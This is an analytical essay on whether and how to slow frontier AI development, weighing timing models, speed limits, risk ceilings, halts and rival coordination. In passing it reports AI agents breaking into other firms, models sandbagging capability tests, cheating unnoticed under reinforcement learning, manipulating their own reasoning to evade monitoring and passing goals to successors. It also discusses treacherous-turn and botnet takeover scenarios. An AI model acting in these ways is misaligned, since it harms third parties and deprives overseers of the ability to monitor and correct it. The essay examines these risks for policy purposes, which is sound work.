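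Gan points out that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the 57 and 69 per cent limits, because Gan lowers the ceiling to match, but it does shrink the benefit of waiting. If the risk at full speed were 5 per cent and every hazard shrank in proportion, the same rule would reduce the risk to about 0.3 per cent, and customers would still go without services for two and a half years. Many people would think the wait worthwhile to cut the risk of permanently losing control of AI by under 5 percentage points, but the decision is much closer than when waiting cuts that risk from 75 per cent to 8.

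The rule also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects people equally well from later ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as AI improves, spending a year on research first works only if research is more productive than the fitted level. Waiting for better models to study doesn't help much either. When Gan assumes that half the knowledge fades and that research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start a year-long pause moves to the tenth month. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the pause comes at the start. Starting the pause much later is dangerous because three-quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months.

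### Deaths during the delay

Waiting could mean lost lives as well as lost services. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

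Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, so that everyone had a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying each year, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent, so the 97 per cent limit is high mainly because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would end ageing.

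Few people who want to slow AI down want to give it up forever, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. These selected results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the delay that gives people alive today the most years of life. In his model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10 per cent a year, a risk of 20 per cent falls to 18 per cent after one year.

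| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than people's risk of dying of something else that year. A short wait is enough if safety work goes quickly. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting isn't worthwhile, because people die in the meantime and the launch is barely safer. The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

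The model probably underestimates these waits. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so an average of 40 remaining years means 2.5 per cent of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only 0.75 per cent of the world's population, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the 8 months in the table become roughly a decade, and the 2.6 years below it become a little over four. The true waits would be slightly shorter, since the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but the correction clearly supports a longer delay.

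If superintelligence would have prevented all of those 62 million deaths, a one-year delay breaks even for people alive today when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 0.75 percentage points. If it would have prevented only a third of them, a reduction of about 0.25 points is enough. This threshold is the *c*/(*G* − *B*) from the start of the argument, counting only lives. A year of safety research might well reduce the risk by more than that, but it would have to do so every year to justify a long slowdown.

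Bostrom's answers also change with what people value. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, centuries of extra life are worth less, so the recommended wait generally gets longer. With a 50 per cent risk that never falls, for example, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the advice changes back to launching at once.

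How long people can wait also depends on their age and health. Someone who is old or very ill has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, while a healthy teenager can wait ten years at little risk. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour going faster. But not everyone whose age might favour an early launch wants one. Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, says there that he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

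#### Going fast first and waiting later

Bostrom suspects that safety work will go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then study it directly. For many of the levels of risk he tries, he finds it best to go quickly until then and pause before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. If safety work before that point is slow, it can even be worth going faster than planned. This plan assumes that developers learn by doing and can contain the finished system while they study it. Someone who fears that the threshold lies before deployment, perhaps during training, has good reason to reject it.

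He also models safety tests during the pause, which riskier systems are more likely to fail. Developers launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In one case, where the system is five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to about 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the pause by two years and slightly increase the risk, because developers no longer wait so long with systems that look safe.

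#### People who don't exist yet

All these figures count only people alive today. A LessWrong commenter complained that the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is correct but assumes away nearly every moral and practical problem, and that people will still quote it to argue for speed. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole truth, but finds it useful to study one part of a complicated question at a time.

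Counting future generations can change whether waiting is worthwhile, because they would lose everything to extinction but very little to a few years' delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for their sake, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. But this doesn't justify unlimited caution, because other catastrophes could happen while people wait. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI.

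### How much risk is growth worth?

AI might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Jones asks how much danger that would justify. He imagines AI that raises living standards by 10 per cent a year and carries a small chance of human extinction each year. The amount Americans will pay to avoid risks to their lives suggests that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

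A 1 per cent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it makes sense to continue. A 2 per cent chance is as bad as losing 12 per cent, so it makes sense to stop at once. Jones says that both probabilities are made up. Nobody can currently tell a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent one, yet a disagreement that small can reverse the decision.

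Even at a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, people shouldn't continue forever. As they get richer, they value extra money less and staying alive more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, that takes 40 years, and they end up 55 times as rich after accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being instead levels off towards a maximum, they stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, after accepting a 4 per cent chance.

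Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting benefits. Without the gamble, living standards would grow by 2 per cent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for three kinds of benefit.

| Benefit if AI goes well | Each doubling adds about the same | Well-being levels off | Well-being levels off faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
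| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the last two columns, unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does, because people who already have plenty can't gain much from more. Halving the death rate justifies far more risk. Longer lives and extinction are both measured in years of life, so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medical progress than on wealth. Anyone arguing for it should explain why AI would cure major diseases soon, and why narrower systems that can't escape human control wouldn't do so almost as well.

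If AI only makes people richer, giving future generations much more weight lowers these limits. In the case of unlimited consumption, the limit in the middle column falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the limit from about 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones gets that 91 per cent by comparing AI now with no AI ever. Later generations would still get the longer lives if AI arrived five years late, so the figure is almost no help in judging a five-year delay. Jones acknowledges that people might do better to wait while safety research lowers the risk, but leaves this out of the calculation. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. Such models are easy to get wrong even when their assumptions are simple. An error in the original code affected the results, and after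 it was corrected, a pause was best in some cases.

### Would people use the extra time well?

Amodei thinks extra time would have been little use in 2023 but would be valuable now. When people first proposed a pause, he writes, nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research and believes that one or two more years, if developers used them well, could greatly reduce the risk.

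He is right that timing matters. A pause gives people more time only with the systems they have when it starts. A six-month pause in 2023 would have given them six more months with GPT-4, but no extra time with the models of 2026. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because later systems have done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have helped.

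Hindsight isn't a fair test of the 2023 proposal, though, just as getting home safely after six drinks doesn't show that driving was a good idea. Time can also be used for more than research on models. Parliaments could have spent six months in 2023 writing laws and training inspectors, neither of which required better models. Amodei makes a similar point about the present when he says that more time for public debate would be good. He runs one of the companies that a pause in 2023 would have held back, though his current proposal would slow it too.

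His reasoning could also justify never slowing down. In 2029, someone might look back on the models of 2026 as the bacteria. If researchers learn more from each generation than from the one before, they always have a reason to build one more before stopping, even though that one might cross the threshold.

The Anthropic experiment in which AI agents outperformed two human researchers suggests that safety research now goes faster. But the results didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so in Gan's model the experiment would count as productive research whose results fade. Gan treats Amodei's claim as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could rely on.

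People who want a slowdown could start to measure that number without building more capable models. Researchers could develop a safety method using only models from 2024, predict how well it would work on models from 2026, and then test the prediction. If such predictions usually came true, a year of research on current models would probably protect people from future ones. If they usually failed, a slowdown would have to rely more on laws, inspections and other work that doesn't depend on understanding the next model in advance.

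The test results must also be able to change what people do. If a company would launch its next system whatever the tests showed, a year of waiting in the worked case would be worth 18 instead of 72, the same as if the company learned nothing.

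## Choose a form of slowing that suits an unknown threshold

A worrying test result helps only if people can still stop once they see it. Häggström illustrates this with a driver doing 90 km/h who knows she is near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that she can hardly see her own hand. He took Amodei's September essay as advice to slow to about 50 km/h, and answered, "You need to stop the car!" After Amodei put numbers on his proposals in November, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 50 had been too generous and changed it to 85 km/h.

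Whether 50 km/h is slow enough depends on how far the driver can see. With 40 metres of visibility, she could stop in time from 50 but not from 90. With five metres, neither speed is safe. A driver who can't see her own hand can't see even that far, so by using this image, Häggström assumes that AI will give almost no warning.

### How slow is slow enough?

For AI, the relevant distance is the **warning margin**, the gap in capability between the first usable warning sign and the point of no return. Slowing down works if AI takes longer to cross this margin than people take to notice the sign and stop. Suppose AI at full speed would cross the margin in two months, while noticing and stopping takes four. The speed would have to fall below half, because at half speed the crossing takes exactly four months. Cutting the speed by only a quarter would postpone the disaster but not prevent it, because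 the crossing would still take less than three months.

People could also meet the condition without slowing development, if they learned to stop in under two months or found a warning sign that appeared early enough. But if no sign appears before the point of no return, the margin is zero and no speed above zero is safe.

The speed of AI development inside the margin is what matters, and it may be higher than today's. If AI research is twice as fast by then, a rule that halves its speed would only return it to today's pace.

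Nobody knows how long the margin before the threshold is. Suppose it could last anything from no time to eight months at full speed, with every length equally likely, and stopping development takes four months at any speed. The chance of stopping in time is then 50 per cent at full speed, 53 per cent if development is about 6 per cent slower, and 72 per cent if it is about 44 per cent slower. The chance reaches 100 per cent only if development has already stopped. These figures are invented, but they suggest that when the margin is unknown, a moderate slowdown can help a fair amount and a token one helps very little.

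Amodei came close to estimating a real margin in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into other firms, he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). If the break-in was the warning sign and a legislature needs 18 months to respond, progress would have to run at less than a third of its present speed on his shorter estimate, and less than two-thirds on the longer one. People might recover from a botnet, even one that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the point of no return could be further off.

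Most proposals for slowing AI take one of four forms, or combine them:

| Form | What people must measure | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | How able each model is | Models below the limit do things nobody expected of them |
| Speed limit | Which models do AI research, and with how much computing power | Milestones arrive almost on the old schedule |
| Risk ceiling | The chance of catastrophe over the coming months | Incidents that assessors called very unlikely keep happening |
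| Halt | Whether anyone is still training more capable models | Hidden training comes to light, or AI leaps ahead when the halt ends |

### Limits triggered by measured capability

A capability limit is a line that developers agree not to cross until they meet some condition. Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November includes two principles of this kind: that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each step. Constantin reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

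OpenAI's proposal suits an unknown threshold in one respect, because nobody has to say where the threshold is. Developers only have to agree not to advance faster than their ability to see what their systems are doing. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

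Eight days earlier, OpenAI's Pachocki had at least proposed a measure, **perplexity**, which expresses a model's loss on a different scale. If the loss is *L*, the perplexity is *e*^*L*, which can be read as the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. In perplexity, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.1.

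The main advantage of perplexity is that developers can forecast it. A company that expects its next model to cross the limit could cancel the training run and never have to contain the finished system. Perplexity also reflects progress that a cap on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a better guide than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

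Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the objections, the first of which is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while OpenAI's o3 has a higher loss, about 0.902, but scores 149. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

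Kaplan also objects that companies can alter the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one isn't equivalent to 0.80 at another, and outsiders can compare only how steeply the loss curves fall. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating that the scorer doesn't notice.

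A perplexity limit might only halve the speed of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. At 52 per cent, people in the example with a two-month margin would get about 3.8 months to stop, but they need more than four. They would get 5.7 months at the low end of Ivanov's range and 2.7 months at the high end. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into the later stages of training.

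So a perplexity limit would work more like a speed limit than a barrier. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combined limit would be harder to get round, but it would also give companies more to dispute.

They could cheat on capability tests too, for instance by training a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, suggests that auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on the same tasks and checking whether its scores jump.

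The condition for passing each limit may be harder to meet than OpenAI's proposal implies. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) describes systems that their developers don't fully understand. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reports two of his reasons for thinking that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to its behaviour. The reasoning now blends with conversation that OpenAI has to supervise, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. If monitoring keeps getting worse as models improve, a limit that depends on it would never lift and would in effect be a halt.

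Pachocki seems prepared for some of this. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but it also wants international coordination to enforce formal safety standards. Pachocki adds that developers can steer progress as well as slow it, and that so far they have mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement.

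### Speed limits

A speed limit can apply throughout AI development, so nobody has to guess where the threshold is before setting one. Amodei's version, in the November essay, targets the loop in which AI improves AI. Since recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, he wants to draw a line somewhere short of full automation. He proposes doing this with a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the period much longer.

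Amodei calls this a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor, but the comparison makes the proposal sound a little stronger than it is. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each reaction triggers fewer others. A waiting period only puts some time between improvements, without reducing how many more each one makes possible.

Research continues during that time because the company keeps using its previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 10 per cent faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that the new model would have finished in 60/1.1 = 54.5 days, so it loses five and a half days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is useful when nobody knows whether an explosion is coming. The AI Futures Project hopes that people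 who doubt the explosion will accept such a rule because it would barely affect the future they expect.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Häggström considers this grossly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude lead to the point of no return, he calculates, the waits would delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because it assumes that nothing advances during the waits and that six generations are still to come.

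In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) assume that research continues during the waits and use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. They estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days, less than half of Häggström's figure, and 60-day waits by about four months. If superintelligence would take a year at full speed, the shorter waits are like slowing from 90 km/h to about 82, and the longer ones to about 67. Gould and Bostock point out that both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

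Lifland (2026) gives similar estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Fourteen-day waits would delay it by about four weeks. Both sets of estimates are the middle of a very wide range, and both rely on the same family of models, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

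In August the AI Futures Project proposed a longer version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Companies might then release models to the public before using them in their own research. This would help address worries about a sudden change in society, because the public would get to know each model before its developers could use it to develop others.

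The project's other kind of speed limit divides a company's computers between uses. At least 70 per cent would serve customers and 25 per cent would do safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because regulators may be unable to tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish the results and most of the code. It could still use that quarter to make its models more capable, but it would be paying for discoveries that its competitors got free.

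According to the project's own modelling, a fixed division like this adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

Outsiders would need to know what happens inside the companies to enforce any of these rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Auditors would also have to look for ways around the rules. For example, a company could get a customer to generate training data with the company's newest model and then buy that data. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

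A waiting period begins after a company has trained a model, so however good the auditors are, it gives no protection if a single training run produces a system that is already past the point of no return. Someone who fears a capability jump that large needs a limit on how much bigger each run can be than the last.

### Ceilings on assessed risk

The first two forms limit capability or speed because these are easier to measure than danger. A risk ceiling limits the danger itself. In the AI Futures Project's August version, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company over a coming period, and the government would require that risk to stay below a maximum, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

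If a risk ceiling worked, it would reward companies for reducing risk in other ways besides slowing down. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor. The company would probably have to withdraw that model under a risk ceiling, whereas a speed limit would let the company keep using it as long as the company waited. A risk ceiling would also give companies a reason to choose designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor, and it would let them go faster whenever they had good evidence that it was safe.

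One per cent a month is still an enormous risk. If three companies each used their full allowance for 17 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project chose one per cent a month because it thought a 40 per cent total was about the best the United States could do without China. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

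Engineers can partly check the aviation figure by counting failures across millions of flights, but nobody could check an AI company's figure that way. If the true risk were 1 per cent a month, the company would have an 89 per cent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and even at 5 per cent a month it would have a 54 per cent chance. So a year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of whether the assessors had the risk right or had put it five times too low. They would have to learn from smaller incidents, by recording in advance how likely they thought each kind was and comparing that with how often it happened.

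Amodei wants a related government power to block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He hopes a clear administrative process would prevent arbitrary judgements. Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, given the state of risk assessment. In August, the AI Futures Project called risk ceilings the ideal system if a government could run them well. It has since argued that they are the wrong way to pace AI for now, and prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

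That change makes sense for an unforeseeable threshold. A risk ceiling depends on a risk estimate that, according to the argument for slowing down, nobody can make. Companies would press assessors to lower the estimate, and a government could press them to raise it for a company it disliked. It is much harder to dispute whether a computer was serving customers.

### Halts

A halt is the only form of slowing that works when the warning margin is zero, and it can also be the easiest to check. The AI Futures Project's first option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computers to serve customers, since a computer busy answering customers can't train a new model. For a longer international halt, governments could limit the computation in any training run and track the chips needed for a larger one.

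Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to allow time for negotiations with China. He doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

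Halting development doesn't by itself show where the threshold is. If developers halt for three years and then restart with no better warning signs, they still have no safety margin and are in as much danger as before. A halt therefore has to be permanent unless it produces something that reduces the danger, such as an earlier warning sign or an alignment method that works. Häggström can accept a permanent halt, since he counts abandoning the project among Amodei's options, but most people who want AI's benefits eventually can't.

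The choice between slowing and halting also depends on how AI systems would go wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked firms that had nothing to do with their task, and people noticed. If dangerous systems usually fail this visibly, weaker ones will probably give some warning, and a large enough slowdown could work. If they behave well until they are strong enough to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the margin may be close to zero at any speed. People who expect that have good reason to agree with Häggström.

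### Could a pause make the next advance steeper?

The **overhang** objection is that computing power keeps growing while developers hold back, so AI will leap ahead when they resume. Suppose a company's computing power quadruples every year, each quadrupling raises its models by one level, and training takes three months. Without a pause, the company reaches level one after 12 months and level two after 24. Suppose instead that it stops training for two years but keeps buying chips. When the pause ends, it has 16 times as much computing power and can go straight to training a level-two model, which it finishes in month 27.

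The two-year pause has delayed level two by only three months. It has also removed the level-one model, which might have given people their warning.

Something similar may already have happened without any pause. OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in 2026, possibly because the company was catching up after two years without larger training runs.

Companies can accumulate ideas and data as well as chips. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate training data before a pause to use afterwards, and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

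A pause could be followed by limits on how quickly companies scale up training. If the company in the example could quadruple the size of its training runs only once a year after the pause, it would reach level one in month 27 and level two in month 39. That would restore both the delay and the intermediate model. But the limits would have to stay in force after the pause ends, when companies would have the most to gain from breaking them.

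Another reply is to stop the chips building up. Companies might buy fewer if they couldn't train on them. But they also need chips to serve customers, and a rule that reserves most computers for serving customers gives companies the money to buy more. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to dry tinder, because AI could advance very fast if an international agreement collapsed after several years. It has proposed that the countries involved be able to destroy one another's computing power if the agreement collapses. It thinks a pause in one country needs this less, because the pause would be short.

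In Gan's model, a steeper advance through the dangerous levels after an early pause reduced the total danger. But that result depends on fast steps being no riskier than slow ones, which people who raise the overhang objection doubt.

The objection is strongest against a long halt that ends all at once. It is weak against a waiting period, because companies keep training and only delay one use of each new model. For the same reason, waiting periods gain little time.

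### The case for starting small

Even people who find 14 days absurd may have a reason to want them, because practice can reduce the time needed to stop, which is part of the warning-margin condition. In the first example, development at full speed crossed the margin in two months, but stopping took four. If rehearsals cut the stopping time to six weeks, people could stop in time without slowing down first.

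The AI Futures Project similarly argues for trying out every form of slowing before anyone needs it. Its members disagree about whether to slow AI sharply now, but they all want a moderate trial to start immediately. For example, companies could begin by giving 5 per cent of their computing power to published safety research, a share small enough that misuse would do little harm. They could raise it to 25 per cent once auditors had learned to spot evasion.

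Waiting for a clear signal before starting is also dangerous. The project points out that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached some milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one. This worry is realistic, because METR and Anthropic have had trouble agreeing on whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

A small step can also have benefits besides delay. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial". Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the rest of the company's research continues. But Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work. *Anthropic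 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay also helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

If a slowdown starts small, people may treat the first step as enough. A government might cite a 14-day rule as proof that it had dealt with the problem, although the rule would do almost nothing about a margin of two months. One safeguard is to write the increases into the rule from the start, so that the wait grows from 14 days to 60 and then to 90 unless the agency finds a reason to stop.

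Regulators could also use small steps to measure the stopping time, which is easier to find than the threshold. An agency could order a company, without notice, to stop using its newest model for research, and then record how long every team and automated process took to comply. The drill might show that the company can stop in a week, or that it doesn't know where all its agents are running. A two-week drill would not show whether the company would stop for six months while a competitor caught up.

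## Allow for rivals who may not slow down

A company that could stop for six months may still refuse because its managers expect a competitor to overtake it. An unforeseeable threshold makes this problem worse. If rivals all knew what level of capability would cause disaster, each would have a selfish reason to stay below it. When nobody knows the level, each company's managers can tell themselves that one more step probably won't reach it.

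### What happens when players can't see the threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with real money in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €20 in a personal fund and could put up to 20 chips into a shared pot. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the pot fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the students announced nonbinding targets and pledges.

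Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of those 20 groups reached it. The other half knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Most of these groups put in fewer than 100 chips, so they were certain to lose the money. Some groups of each kind also didn't know exactly how large the loss would be, but this made little difference compared with not knowing the threshold.

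The students' incentives explain why. Suppose a group is heading for exactly 150 chips and knows that it needs 150. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents (the €1 price minus the 5 cents the student would have got back) but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the same chip changes the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to that student. The student now gains by holding it back, even though the chip would have been worth €2 to the ten students together.

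In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range of possible thresholds. An expensive chip is worth giving if €15 divided by that width is more than 95 cents, so cooperation should break down once the range is wider than about 16 chips. As predicted, groups often avoided the loss when the range was 145 to 155, but almost always failed when it was 140 to 160 or wider. Better forecasts of an AI threshold might therefore not improve cooperation until they become quite precise.

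It isn't clear how far this applies to a few AI companies and two leading states. The students chose once and couldn't punish anyone, while AI companies watch one another for years and governments can fine them. The size of the loss matters too. With a loss of €150, selfish players wouldn't give up until the range was almost 160 chips wide, and an executive who thinks a bad crossing would kill everyone is closer to that case.

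Other differences make restraint harder in AI than in the games. The students all accepted that there was a threshold, but AI developers and governments don't all agree that AI has one. Each chip in the games also counted equally, whereas the fastest developer determines when AI crosses the threshold, so four careful companies achieve little if a fifth carries on. The first developer to reach it may also gain a great deal of money and power. The games are a good reason not to rely on fear of the threshold to restrain everyone, but we can't use them to estimate how likely AI companies are to fail to hold back.

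They also suggest a remedy. A fine of €1 for every chip withheld would have made contributing the self-interested choice, however uncertain the threshold was. Rivals may still be able to agree on a rule and a penalty for breaking it, even if they can't agree where the danger lies.

### Should one company stop alone?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In *Against SURA* (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), Scott Alexander, who had earlier criticised Cowen's case for pressing ahead with AI, argued that safety-minded people should not make a general policy of acting as Coxon did.

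Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA as the view that a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects others to keep racing. On this view, its employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a country that sees the danger should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

Alexander would prefer a pause that binds everyone, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the safety-minded companies widen their lead and pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous. They then use their lead to make one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. If they stop now, they will have no lead to use. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*,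 a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, that developers need a lead to afford expensive precautions. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

The disagreement can be put into numbers. Suppose that if a company stopped, the chance of catastrophe would fall by *y* percentage points if its rivals followed, and rise by *x* points if they didn't, because less careful people would then be in front. If *p* is the chance that the rivals follow, stopping is worthwhile when *p* is more than *x*/(*x* + *y*). With *y* at 20, *p* must be more than 20 per cent if *x* is 5, but only more than about 5 per cent if *x* is 1. So a company that considers itself much safer than its rivals needs a higher chance that they will follow before it stops.

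*x* may be small. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for alignment when the time comes. Amodei estimates that greatly reducing the risk would take another year or two. A month might allow more testing, but it wouldn't be enough to reduce the risk that much. Plan C therefore needs the leading companies to pause *together*, so they can use their shared lead over everyone else. Pace (2026) reports in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* that this is Alexander's second choice, after a pause that includes governments, and that Alexander accepts the companies might fail to arrange it.

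It is harder to tell whether stopping persuades anyone. Mowshowitz thinks that resigning and raising the alarm obviously works. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. But Pachocki had published his own warning two days before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, so we can't say how much of the attention was due to the resignation. Getting a competitor to slow down is also harder than getting attention.

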